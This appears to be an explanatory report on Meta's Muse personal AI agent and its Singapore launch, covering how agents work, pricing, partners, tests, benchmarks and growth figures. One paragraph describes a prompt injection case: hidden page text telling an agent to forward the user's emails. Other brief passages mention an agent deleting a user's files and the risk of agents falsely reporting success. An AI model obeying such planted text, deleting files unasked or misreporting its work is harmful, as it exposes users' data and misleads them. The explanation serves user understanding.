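# Meta's Muse personal AI agent in Singapore: the October 2026 launch, its safeguards, and the rules that apply

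## What did Meta launch in Singapore in October 2026?

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in Singapore on 28 October 2026, after first releasing it in the United States in September. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a restaurant table or sending an email, while an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Users write to Muse as they would text a friend, and they can give it a name and an avatar, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

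People in Singapore could first download the Muse app on 28 October, according to Koh (2026), whose *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore* reported the launch for the Straits Times, a Singapore daily, at 8.35 that morning. Siew (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent goes live in Singapore as concerns deepen*, wrote on the 29th that Muse had gone live the day before. Some coverage dates the launch to 27 October because of the time difference. When Koh's report appeared, it was still late afternoon on the 27th at Meta's headquarters in California.

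People in Singapore can get Muse from Apple's App Store or Google Play, or use it in a web browser. Americans can also message it inside WhatsApp, according to Meta's US launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, but Koh mentions only the app and the website for Singapore. Koh gives no separate age limit for Singapore, but it is very probably 18. Meta opened Muse to people aged 18 and over in the United States, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), and Cole (2026), in *Meta Launches Muse in UK With 18-and-Over Access*, reported the same rule for Britain in November.

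In a statement on launch day, Nicole Tan, the managing director of Meta Singapore, described Muse as a personal agent "built to help make everyday life easier". Meta added that Muse handles tasks and projects for people and turns long-term goals into action plans. Koh found that new users see a message when they register saying that Muse may make mistakes and that they should review its work.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

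Both kinds of program depend on a language model, which is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It writes by repeating that prediction, adding a small piece of text each time. Further training makes it more likely to produce answers that people find useful. At its American launch, Muse ran on Muse Spark, which Meta called its most capable model to date.

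The small pieces are called tokens. A short common word is usually one token and a long or rare word may take several, so a request like "book dinner for eight" is about four tokens. Tokens matter to the user mainly because they measure how much work the model does, and therefore what it costs to run. The count includes both what the model reads and what it writes.

DANAMIC's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Free to Test at New Bahru* (2026) reports that Meta proposes using Muse for tasks such as booking a table for reunion dinner. Many Singaporean families hold this dinner on the eve of Chinese New Year, and good tables go early. A chatbot asked for help would list suitable restaurants and perhaps draft a polite message to send them, but the person would have to do the rest.

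An agent puts the same sort of model inside a loop. In outline, the surrounding program gives the model the user's request and a list of actions it can take, such as loading a web page, filling in a form, reading the calendar or asking the user a question. The model's output is still text, but it now names one of those actions. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. If the restaurant's booking page shows no tables left at seven, the next output might be a search for a table at half past eight, or for another restaurant. The loop continues until Muse has a table, gives up, or reaches a step that needs the user's consent.

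A chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake. If an agent picks the wrong evening, the family may end up with a booking for that evening. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News makes a similar distinction using office email. A chatbot helps to word a reply, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out an answer and send it on its own. Meta, however, says that Muse always asks before it sends an email or buys something.

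Meta runs each user's agent on a separate virtual machine, a computer that exists as software, and calls this machine Muse Secure VM. One large physical server can run many virtual machines side by side, each with its own files and programs, and a barrier between them keeps a program in one from reading the files in another. Each agent's machine has a browser, a file system and a terminal (a window for typed commands), according to the news site iPhone in Canada (2026). Because the machine is in Meta's cloud and not on the user's phone, Muse can keep working after the user closes the app. It could, for example, check the restaurant's page for cancellations all night.

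A connector is a link that the user authorises between Muse and another service, such as Gmail. It lets Muse send requests directly to the service. Otherwise, Muse has to use its browser, reading pages and filling in forms roughly as a person would. For the dinner, Muse could find last year's booking confirmation through Gmail and check the user's calendar for free evenings. Users can limit a connector to read-only access, which Koh says prevents Muse from sending messages, changing files or making purchases.

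Connectors also make an old weakness of language models more serious. A model processes the user's request and a restaurant's web page as one stream of tokens, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text in a web page, email or file to make an agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. For example, a booking page might include white text on a white background that tells any AI assistant to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. A chatbot without access to the inbox could do little more than give a strange answer, but an agent with a Gmail connector may be able to forward the emails, depending on its permissions and the checks around it.

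### The price

Muse is free up to a weekly limit, and people who want more can subscribe. Meta says the free allowance covers most of what people need. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the "vast majority of users" of the American version should manage within the free tier, and that subscriptions from heavy users help cover the cost of computing. Neither statement includes a figure, so new users cannot tell in advance how much they can do for free each week.

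The limit makes sense because each turn of an agent's loop runs the model again, often over a page of text it has just fetched. A booking that takes thirty turns can use many times the tokens of a single chatbot answer. According to Koh, subscribers pay for more "Muse tokens or credits". Koh does not explain whether a Muse token equals one of the model's own tokens or is a billing unit that Meta defines some other way.

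Koh reports that subscriptions cost between $22 and $139, without naming the currency or the billing period. The prices are probably in Singapore dollars, as a bare dollar sign in a Singapore newspaper normally means, and probably monthly, since the American plans cost US$20 and US$100 a month. The more expensive American plan costs five times as much as the cheaper one, whereas $139 is more than six times $22, so converting the American prices and adding the same rate of tax to both would not produce the Singapore ones. Meta may set its Singapore prices separately, or the lower figure may be a discounted rate. There may also be a plan in the middle, since Koh gives only a range. The safest summary is that Meta offers a free tier and at least two paid ones, probably at S$22 and S$139 a month.

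Muse carried no advertising at its American launch, though Wang told Axios that Meta was looking at ways to earn money from commerce.

### The local partners

Meta announced eight partners for Singapore. Shopee and Lazada are online marketplaces. Grab is a ride-hailing and payment app, and ShopBack is a payment app that also gives cashback. Singapore Airlines, Agoda, Klook and Trip.com sell travel. DANAMIC, a Singapore lifestyle site, observed that the list includes most of the apps Singaporeans open when planning a holiday or a big family meal.

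Only some of the connections Meta had arranged were ready at launch. Koh wrote that users would be able to connect the eight partners "progressively", and CNA's *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Singapore* (2026) reported that some connector features would arrive later. Neither account gives a full list of the partners that worked on 28 October.

The best evidence on that point comes from Agoda, one of the partners. In a press release of 30 October, it announced that its connector was available in Muse for finding destinations, booking hotels and managing itineraries, and called itself the first travel platform in the region with an active one. Agoda has an interest in being first, but if its claim is right, Klook and Trip.com had no working connector when Agoda's went live, and neither did Singapore Airlines if an airline counts as a travel platform. Marketing-Interactive reported in *Klook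 and Meta put AI in the travel agent's seat* that Klook had an agreement with Meta to let people find and book activities by talking to Muse, but that service may have started later. Agoda's claim doesn't cover Shopee, Lazada, Grab or ShopBack, and it remains unclear whether their connectors worked on the first day.

Users can, however, open some of their own accounts to Muse. Koh lists Gmail, Instagram and Calendar among them, and in the newspaper's trial Muse picked up an overseas trip from the reporter's iPhone calendar. If Muse has no connector for a service, it can still use its browser to compare prices or reserve a table on an ordinary website, provided that the site allows agents.

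### The order of launches

Singapore was the fourth country to get Muse. The United States got it first, on 8 September 2026, and Canada got it on 18 September. Koh gives 8 September for both countries, which is wrong for Canada: iPhone in Canada reported that day that the Canadian App Store did not yet list the app. On 18 September, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026) quoted Meta's "Made it to Canada" post on X from that afternoon and reported that the app had arrived.

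Meta then launched Muse in Japan, its first market outside North America, on Friday 23 October, according to Japan Today's *Meta launches personal AI agent Muse in Japan*. Singapore followed five days later, as the first country in Southeast Asia to get Muse. *Meta's Muse AI agents are now available to users in Singapore* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the region as a key growth area for the company. The Singapore launch was the fourth, just over seven weeks after the first, and Britain came next in late November. Meta also held a free walk-in event at Singapore's New Bahru complex on 21 and 22 November, where visitors could try Muse.

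### Is it the first of its kind?

Meta called Muse "the world's first personal AI agent built for everyone" at its American launch and again in Singapore, where DANAMIC attributed the description to Meta. The phrase would be false if it meant that Muse was the first personal agent. People were already using OpenClaw, an open-source agent (one whose code anyone may use and change), for personal tasks. Axios recalls that a Meta employee, Summer Yue, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and then said it had deleted files from her Mac.

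The claim therefore depends on "built for everyone", for which Meta has a better case. Koh, who accepts a version of the claim, writes that OpenClaw and OpenAI's Dots have focused heavily on office work and software development. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) describes OpenClaw as popular among developers and programmers but not yet widespread, though it calls Muse only one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company. Muse also had at least one close rival in Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and Blake described Muse as essentially Meta's version of it. Muse can fairly be called one of the first agents for people with no technical experience, although it is so far available only to adults in a handful of countries.

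## What can Muse do for someone in Singapore, and how well does it work?

Muse can compare prices, book flights, hotels and restaurant tables, sort through email, and watch websites or a calendar for things its user would want to know. Testers have mostly liked the searching and watching. There is much less evidence on tasks where Muse changes something in the outside world. In the most detailed test from Singapore, it booked a restaurant table and then could not cancel it.

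### Connectors and the browser

Muse can reach another service through a connector or through its own browser. A connector returns results in a fixed format, such as a list of hotels in Bangkok for two nights under $200, so Muse doesn't have to interpret a web page. But the service decides which requests its connector accepts, so a user who wants to dispute a refund with Agoda, for example, may still have to contact the company. According to the technology site tbreak, users connect their apps one at a time, and the options include email, calendars, health and fitness services, smart-home tools, shopping, music and events.

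tbreak reports that Muse can use its browser when a service has no public API (a way for other programs to send it requests), and that the user supplies any login the site needs. Suppose a small shoe shop in Singapore sells through its own website and has no connector. Muse can open the site, read the price, compare it with prices elsewhere, put the shoes in the basket and fill in the delivery form, then ask the user before paying. The user can watch the browser throughout. Koh notes that users can also stop Muse and take over at any time, which would help if the shop sends a login code to the user's phone.

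Muse has to work through a site page by page, which uses more tokens than a single request and gives it more chances to make a mistake. A pop-up or a redesigned checkout page may be enough to cause one. Without a login, Muse sees only the prices shown to any visitor, so it could miss a member's discount. Amazon blocks agents, and Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use them.

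Meta also claims that Muse can write its own software when a task needs a tool that doesn't exist yet. Kannan, who reported the claim for the Malaysian site SoyaCincau, could not try it because Muse wasn't available in Malaysia. The claim is plausible because each agent's virtual machine has a terminal where it can run programs. A user might benefit without noticing, for example by asking Muse to split the costs of a group holiday and getting back a working web page. According to tbreak, Muse can make a range of things, including documents, PDFs, web pages and interactive dashboards.

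### Memory and unprompted suggestions

A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so an agent's memory is usually a set of notes stored outside the model. The surrounding program saves details from past conversations and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when the user makes a new request. Each user has one long-running conversation with Muse, according to TWiT's *What Is an AI Agent?* (2026), an article based on an episode of the podcast *Hands-On AI*. Social Media Today reports that Meta also connects Muse to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles to give it more context.

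Meta says Muse can act on details a user has mentioned only once. In its examples, Muse turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu for a dinner party, and takes account of the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. This is convenient when the details are still correct, but if a guest is no longer vegetarian, Muse may plan the wrong menu without the user noticing why. Users can tell Muse to forget specific things it has learned.

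Muse can also start a conversation itself. An agent's software can run its model at set times, or when a price or calendar entry changes, while an ordinary chatbot runs its model only when the user writes something. For example, Siew says Muse can prompt the user to confirm an airline booking if the ticket price has dropped.

The same arrangement lets Muse keep working after the user closes the app. Meta says it comes back to the user when something changes or when it needs approval. tbreak describes a goals system for longer projects, such as training for a race, that tracks progress and suggests next steps. Because closing the app doesn't cancel a task, someone who changes their mind about a booking should tell Muse.

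### A weekend trip, step by step

Suppose that on a Monday, a user in Singapore asks Muse to arrange a weekend in Bangkok for two, with a good dinner on Saturday, for a total of under $1,200. The user has already connected a calendar and Agoda, and stored a login for Singapore Airlines. The trip is invented, but its steps follow Meta's and testers' accounts of how Muse works.

| Step | Kind | What happens |
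|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads | Muse checks the calendar and finds a meeting that ends at 5pm on Friday. Its notes mention that the user's partner is allergic to shellfish. |
| 2 | Decides | It limits the search to flights after 8pm on Friday and sets aside about half the budget for them. |
| 3 | Reads | It gets fares from Singapore Airlines, through the connector if that is working and otherwise in the browser. It gets hotel prices through the Agoda connector. |
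| 4 | Decides | It chooses a flight and a hotel that fit the budget together, and keeps one alternative for each. |
| 5 | Reads | It opens several restaurants' booking pages in the browser and finds a table at 7.30pm on Saturday. |
| 6 | Asks | It sends the plan with prices and asks the user to approve the flight and the hotel. |
| 7 | Acts | It buys the flight and then books the hotel. |
| 8 | Acts | It fills in the restaurant's form and mentions the allergy. |
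| 9 | Acts | It adds the bookings to the calendar, if the user has allowed it to make changes there. |
| 10 | Reads | Over the next few days, with the app closed, it checks the hotel's price and the entry rules for Thailand. |
| 11 | Asks | If a cheaper room appears, it asks whether to switch. |

Here Muse looks for the flight, the hotel and the table before it pays for any of them, so the user won't end up with tickets to a city where every suitable hotel is full. Muse might not choose that order by itself, so a cautious user would ask for it.

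Step 8 is the least certain. Meta promises that Muse will ask before it makes a purchase or sends an email, but booking a table without a deposit is neither. Axios reports that Muse needs approval for more sensitive actions but can go ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised, so it might book the table without asking again.

A long errand also needs each step to be very reliable. If each of the eleven steps independently had a 95% chance of going right, the chance of a trip with no errors would be 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. At 99% per step, it would be about 90%. These rates are illustrative. A real agent can notice some of its mistakes and try again, and the user may catch others at step 6. Still, an agent that does one step very well in a demonstration can fail quite often at a whole trip.

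### The Straits Times test

In the newspaper's test, which Koh described in the launch-day report, Muse did some things without being asked. It monitored weather forecasts online and sent reminders to bring an umbrella. It also found an overseas trip in the reporter's iPhone calendar and flagged the visa requirements for business travel and the digital arrival card the traveller would need.

The travel warning is the more impressive of the two. Muse had to identify the trip, connect it with the destination's entry rules and pick out those for business visitors, without being asked. Koh does not name the country or say whether the advice was correct in every detail. Visa rules depend on the traveller's passport as well as the destination, so a warning like this is worth checking against the government's website.

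Muse had mixed results with restaurants. It made a reservation easily, but to cancel it, Muse tried to log in to a nonexistent account on the booking platform Chope, and the booking stood. Muse had probably booked as a guest, in which case it should have looked for a cancellation link in the confirmation message. A missed cancellation is the more worrying kind of failure, because a diner who assumes that Muse has cancelled may be charged if the restaurant has a no-show fee.

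Muse also suggested a restaurant that had recently closed for good, because Google's information about it was out of date. A person relying on Google would have made the same mistake. It would probably have done little harm, since there would have been no table to book, but someone who only wanted a recommendation might have travelled there for nothing.

Koh concluded that the agent is not always perfect and "requires hand-holding in some scenarios", which fits the results. The Bangkok trip involves three separate bookings, and so potentially three cancellations. Given the results, it seems sensible for the user to keep each confirmation message and check that any cancellation has gone through.

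### Reviews from North America

The most detailed favourable review is *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (Radochia, 2026), from the technology site Android Authority. Radochia used Muse mainly to find and filter things. He collects vintage electronics, such as Palm handheld computers and Apple PowerBooks, and told Muse to search eBay twice a day for the best deals. Some items on the first list were in bad condition, and others did not quite match what he wanted. He then told Muse to include only items that were new in the box or in excellent condition and had a fixed "Buy It Now" price, and to sort them by newest listing. After that, he wrote, it "worked perfectly" and replaced about 30 minutes of searching each night.

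Radochia also had Muse collect news stories every couple of hours, which took a few messages to get right. He then connected his Gmail account so Muse could pick out public relations emails offering products to review. It found an important one he had missed, and tracked whether he had replied and what the agencies sent back. He did not report buying anything through Muse, and said he was unsure how comfortable he was with AI making purchases for him.

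His review also gives a rough idea of how far the free allowance goes. These tasks together used about 6% of his weekly allowance each day, or roughly 42% over a week. He put the weekly limit at 500 million tokens on the cheaper American plan and 3 billion on the more expensive one. If Meta sets the same free limit in Singapore, a user there who wants a few daily searches and a sorted inbox could probably stay on the free tier. tbreak reports that people need a payment card to sign up even for the free service.

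Other reviewers were mostly positive too, though they said less about reliability. In Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, Bell (2026) found very little learning curve after a few days of testing. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* predicted in its headline that personal agents will probably change the world, and The Week's *Muse* (2026) quoted a description of Muse as "genuinely impressive". At least one account was more critical. The News International's *Meta's Muse AI took over real life tasks, here's where it failed* (2026) reported on a writer who gave Muse jobs involving email, credit cards, health data and children's schedules.

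Radochia's success and the Chope failure are consistent because they involved different kinds of task. If Muse produces a poor list of second-hand laptops, the user loses a minute and has to send a correction, and Muse can improve the list over several attempts. Cancelling a booking has to work before a deadline, on a website that Muse does not control. Radochia's week included many tasks that Muse could retry and hardly any with constraints like these.

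### Which model runs Muse?

Muse runs on Meta's Muse Spark model. The newest version at Muse's American launch was Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had released six days earlier, on 2 September. It was the fourth version since April, according to Laurent (2026) in *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide*. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, Wang called it "very competitive with frontier models" and said its usability improvements would help with personal agents.

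On 12 October, just over two weeks before the Singapore launch, Meta announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta promised in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that Wonder would "soon" power parts of Muse, starting with subscribers, and that Meta would later use Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone. It is unclear whether Wonder has reached users in Singapore. Free users there most likely still have Muse Spark, while subscribers may have Wonder for some tasks.

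Meta offers Wonder Full only to subscribers of Muse Code, a separate tool for programmers, and has not announced it for the Muse app. The names are easy to confuse, and The Rundown University's *Meta Muse Wonder* (2026) advises people to confirm which one their account offers. The distinction matters because some of the best published scores are for Wonder Full.

Meta highlights two abilities in the new models that would be useful to a personal agent. "Active Memory" means carrying details from one conversation to another and retrieving them when they matter. "Active Focus" means continuing with a difficult task by trying other approaches, asking for clarification and checking in before important actions. If Muse's model had been better at Active Focus, it might have tried another way to cancel the Chope booking.

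### Benchmark results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. The broadest score available for the new models is the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from several benchmarks of economically useful tasks. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gave the index scores the day after the release. *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (Le Fil IA, 2026) includes parts of Meta's own published comparison. In the table below, the Claude models are Anthropic's and GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's.

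| Benchmark | What it tests | Meta's model | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | A mix of economically useful tasks | Wonder Full: 56 | Opus 5.5: 58; Sonnet 5.5: 56; GPT-6 Astra: 53 |
| MemoryBench | Memory | Wonder: 85.6 | Lower for all four other models compared |
| ProgramBench | Programming | Wonder: 50.0 | Opus 5.5: 70.5 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | Wonder Full: 79.0 | Opus 5.5: 74.2; GPT-6 Astra: 74.1 |

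Wonder Full was close to the best models in October and led on 6 of the 14 rows in Meta's table. Wonder, the model meant for Muse, had the highest memory score but was far behind Opus 5.5 on ProgramBench. That weakness should matter little to someone booking dinner. The memory result is more relevant, though Meta chose which tests to include. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then, so the table shows where Meta stood at the Singapore launch but is out of date as a ranking.

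*Meta Sparks A Price War* gives Muse Spark 1.1 a score of 51 on the Intelligence Index. Meta released that version in July, and it was two versions behind the current one when Muse launched. It was cheap to run, at an average of $0.26 per task in the index. The score came from a setting at which the model reasons at length before answering. That makes each answer more expensive, so a free consumer app may well use a lower setting and perform somewhat worse than the score suggests.

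Two other tests in Meta's evaluation come closer to what an agent has to do. FocusBench tests whether a model keeps going when its environment changes, and SWE-Marathon tests work on long software projects (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). Meta also used tasks from law, finance and health. In Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, for example, a model must produce legal documents from source material while following detailed instructions.

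Meta compared how Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder Full handle unfamiliar tasks. At several levels of reasoning effort, it plotted each model's score on the kinds of task its later training had targeted against its average score on kinds it had not targeted. Both models did better on the unfamiliar tasks when they had more computing time. But Wonder Full scored higher on them than Spark's trend would predict from Wonder Full's score on the familiar ones, which Meta attributes to a larger and stronger base model. Errands often combine details in unfamiliar ways, such as a Thai restaurant's booking form and a guest's allergy, so this improvement should carry over to Muse, although Meta measured it in Wonder Full.

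Independent testing of Wonder has been limited. The Rundown University gave it a brief for a workshop, changed the attendance, then added a scheduling conflict that made the plan impossible. Wonder passed all three checks. It used no tools and took no outside actions, so the exercise tested its planning but not the part of the job where Muse failed in Singapore.

Meta acknowledges that the Wonder models can give inaccurate or biased answers, make errors in multi-step reasoning, and have trouble with spatial understanding. According to Pogorelec, Meta also warns that performance can vary by language and recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action. The language warning is relevant in Singapore, where some users will write to Muse in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil, or mix these languages with English.

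### How often does Muse succeed?

Nobody outside Meta can yet say reliably how well Muse handles everyday errands. Meta's launch announcement gives no success rate for them, and the reviews cover far too few to estimate one. The successes and failures in the Straits Times test don't yield a meaningful percentage either, because Koh reported a handful of notable results rather than a random sample.

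Even a perfect run in a review would be weak evidence that Muse is reliable. An agent that fails at one booking in four will still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). With dozens of journalists trying Muse, a few could easily have a flawless week even if it is not very dependable. Equally, the Chope failure may turn out to be unusual.

The North American reviews are also of limited use to readers in Singapore. Radochia's results depended on eBay and Gmail, so they don't show how well Muse works with Chope, Shopee or a neighbourhood restaurant's website. Muse may have changed since the reviews, because Meta can update the model and the program around it without releasing a new app.

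A better test would give Muse a few hundred errands on Singaporean sites, including cancellations and refunds, and count how many it finished correctly without help. It would also record how often Muse reported success when it had failed. These false reports may matter more than the completion rate to a user who has closed the app and isn't checking the work.

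## Why is Meta building a personal agent, and how far has it spread?

Meta wants Muse to serve billions of people. By early November 2026, it had just over 11 million users in the United States and Canada. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, treats reaching billions as both a mission and a business strategy, and his plans for making money from Muse depend on it.

### An agent for billions of people

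Zuckerberg described this goal months before Muse came out. In a Facebook post sharing Meta's results for the first quarter of 2026, he wrote that the company was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people", according to exchange4media's *Meta on track for personal superintelligence*. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, but Zuckerberg uses "personal superintelligence" more loosely, for an agent that understands a person's goals and helps with things like friendships, saving money or running a business. On the second-quarter investor call, he predicted that billions of people would rely on personal agents, as PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* reported. He also published a 6,500-word manifesto that summer, which Axios says presented a personal agent as a key next step for Meta. The Next Web's *Meta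 launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that he expects billions of people to have agents within five years.

Zuckerberg explained the plan most fully on the earnings call of 21 October. East Money (东方财富网) published an abridged Chinese translation of his speech in *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). He recalled saying at Connect, Meta's annual conference, that the company would release new virtual-reality hardware only after a major technical breakthrough. He said Meta would now adjust the pace of that investment and put personal superintelligence first. Muse was due on Meta's smart glasses in November, with a separate device called the Muse Charm to follow.

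Zuckerberg gave two reasons for wanting billions of users. The first is that giving everyone capable AI spreads power, and a balance of power keeps people safe. The second is that agents become more useful as their number grows, because they can work with each other. For example, two friends' Muse agents might compare calendars and choose an evening for dinner. The second reason is more convincing than the first, because every Muse agent runs in Meta's cloud, so billions of people would gain new abilities but depend on one company for them.

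Much of Zuckerberg's speech consisted of forecasts. He said Meta is building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion Muse users, which will take several years. Muse currently uses a lot of computing, and he expected it to become more than ten times as efficient within a year. If use per person stays the same, a tenfold gain would let the capacity that now serves 11 million people serve about 110 million. Meta would still need about nine times its current capacity to serve a billion.

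### How Muse could make money

Under the plan Zuckerberg described, most people will use Muse for free, merchants will pay a commission on purchases Muse helps make, and people who want the best models or a lot of computing will subscribe. Businesses can also subscribe, to find customers through Muse or to use it at work. When Muse launched in September, Alexandr Wang said only that Meta was exploring commerce. Six weeks later the commission was part of the business model, although it is unclear whether any merchant had paid one.

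Muse carries no advertising, but it could help Meta sell ads on its other services. Zuckerberg said users would be able to link Muse to those services to improve the content and ads they see there. Meta also promises to keep conversations with Muse out of its advertising systems, so such a link would presumably need the user's consent. Advertising brought in US$63.1 billion of Meta's US$64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, so a 1% increase in advertising revenue would be worth about US$630 million a quarter.

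Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps. He said on the call that those apps bring in several hundred dollars a year from the average American user. But according to 东方财富网, he added that the figure referred to what Muse users bring in across all of Meta's apps. If his forecast counts revenue the same way, it would include revenue from the ads a Muse user sees on Instagram, which would make it much less ambitious than it sounds.

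A rough estimate shows how far Muse would have to go without that help. Suppose 5% of users pay US$20 a month, a quarter of users spend US$200 through Muse every month, and merchants pay a 5% commission. Subscriptions would bring in US$12 per user a year and commissions US$30, for a total of US$42. The quarter of users and the US$200 are based on the call, where Zuckerberg said that over a quarter of users did something related to shopping and that the average order was above US$200. The subscription rate, the commission and the monthly purchase are assumptions, and assuming a purchase every month is probably generous.

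At US$42 each, 11 million users would bring in about US$460 million a year. Meta expects capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, in its case mainly servers, data centres and networks) of US$135 billion to US$145 billion in 2026, after raising the bottom of that range in October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026). Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, wrote that capital expenditure had nearly doubled in a year. Muse's income would cover about 0.3% of the 2026 spending. The comparison is a little unfair, since the same hardware also trains Meta's models and selects posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram.

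Meta can afford the cost for now. Meta (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell from 40% to 20% in a year. Without a US$9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement, the margin would have been about 35%. However, Meta spent US$2.1 billion more cash in the quarter than it took in, including investment. Zuckerberg said Muse could become highly profitable within several years if its efficiency keeps improving quickly.

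### Accounts, downloads and active users

Published figures for Muse's popularity measure different things. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* for the Associated Press, reported Zuckerberg's figure for the number of people who had set up accounts. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* drew on Meta's internal data. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reported estimates by Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. The latest total comes from Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*.

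| When | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks after the September launch | People who gave Muse at least one prompt a week | Over 3 million |
| Weeks after the September launch | People who used Muse in any way at least once a week | Over 4 million |
| 21 October | Estimated downloads in the United States | 10.2 million |
| 21 October | People in the United States and Canada who had set up an account | Over 10 million |
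| 21 October | Share of those people who used Muse on a given day | About 25% |
| 9 November | "Users" in the United States and Canada | Over 11 million |

The account total is the weakest measure of how useful people find Muse, because it includes people who tried it once and lost interest. If a quarter of 10 million accounts were active on a typical day, that would be about 2.5 million people. The Information's weekly figures include at least several hundred thousand people who used Muse without giving it a prompt, perhaps by reading a reminder or approving an action.

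The download and account figures are so close largely by coincidence. Some people download the app but never finish setting it up, while others use Muse in a browser without downloading the app. The download estimate also leaves out Canada.

Sensor Tower put seven-day retention in the United States at 30%. This usually means the share of people who open an app on the seventh day after installing it. Zuckerberg said Muse's early retention was more than twice that of Threads, Meta's rival to X, and higher than the early retention of other AI apps. He also credited Muse Wonder, the newer model, with improving activity and retention, which suggests that at least some people in North America were already using it in Muse.

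Growth there seems to have slowed after the first six weeks. Muse gained an average of at least 230,000 accounts a day between 8 September and 21 October. Over the next 19 days, the total went from more than 10 million to more than 11 million. Even a rise from exactly 10 million to just under 12 million would average about 105,000 a day. Ingham's count may date from before 9 November or use a different definition, but the drop is large enough that some slowdown is likely.

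Meta also paid for much of the early attention. Sensor Tower estimated that Meta devoted 39% of its advertising spending to Muse in the first part of October, up from 23% in September. In the United States, Muse rose from 73rd to 21st among all brands by the number of times people saw its ads. It is hard to know how many of the 10 million would have signed up without the ads.

None of these figures includes Singapore. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported the North American account total to readers there six days before the local launch. That total equals roughly 3% of the population of the United States and Canada. The same share in Singapore would be about 180,000 people, though uptake there could easily be higher or lower.

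### Why Singapore came early

Meta does not appear to have said why it chose Singapore as the fourth country. One possible reason is that its regional headquarters is there, as Meta mentioned when it announced a programme for Asia-Pacific start-ups. It already has staff in the city who can negotiate with local companies and deal with problems after a launch.

The partners are probably a better explanation. Most of the eight operate in several Southeast Asian countries. If their connectors work in Singapore, Meta may be able to reuse much of the work in Malaysia or Thailand.

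Computing costs may also have mattered. Meta had not yet released Muse worldwide because it was expensive to run, according to 东方财富网. Singapore has only about six million people, so even a very popular launch there would add little to the bill. But Meta had launched Muse in Japan, which has about twenty times as many people, five days earlier, so cost can't be the whole explanation.

Meta had also worked with the Singapore government before. In 2025 it ran the Llama Incubator Program, its first such program in the Asia-Pacific region, to help start-ups, small companies and public agencies build products with its Llama models. Meta listed the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which writes Singapore's AI governance frameworks, among its government partners. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board, more than 100 organisations attended the first workshop and 40 went on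 to six months of mentoring. The training included IMDA's guidance and tools for testing the safety of programs built on language models.

That programme gave Meta contacts in the agencies that would take an interest in Muse. But it was for developers, and there is no sign that officials invited Muse to Singapore or approved it in advance. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said at the programme's closing event that AI in Singapore had moved from the fringe to the mainstream. Her remark fits with an early launch but is weak evidence about consumers' use of AI, since the programme was about how organisations use it.

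### Britain and the European Union

Muse reached Britain on 24 November. Levytam (2026) reported in *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* that people there could use it on iPhones, Android phones, the web and WhatsApp, with support for local retailers and travel services. WhatsApp is the notable difference from Koh's account of the Singapore launch.

The British launch also attracted more official attention. *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026), published by Politico, said that regulators would be watching carefully. Ingham had reported two weeks earlier that regulators were warning of risks to consumers. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) mentioned continuing concerns about what user data the agent might be accessing.

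On 7 December, Meta announced that Muse was available in the European Union. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests using it to book a ski weekend in the French Alps or find handmade gifts at Berlin's Christmas markets. The EU launch is by far the largest expansion since the American one. The five countries that already had Muse have about 580 million people together, and the EU has about 450 million. Less than seven weeks earlier, cost had been a reason not to release Muse everywhere. Either Muse has become cheaper to run, or Meta has decided to accept the expense.

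### Rival agents

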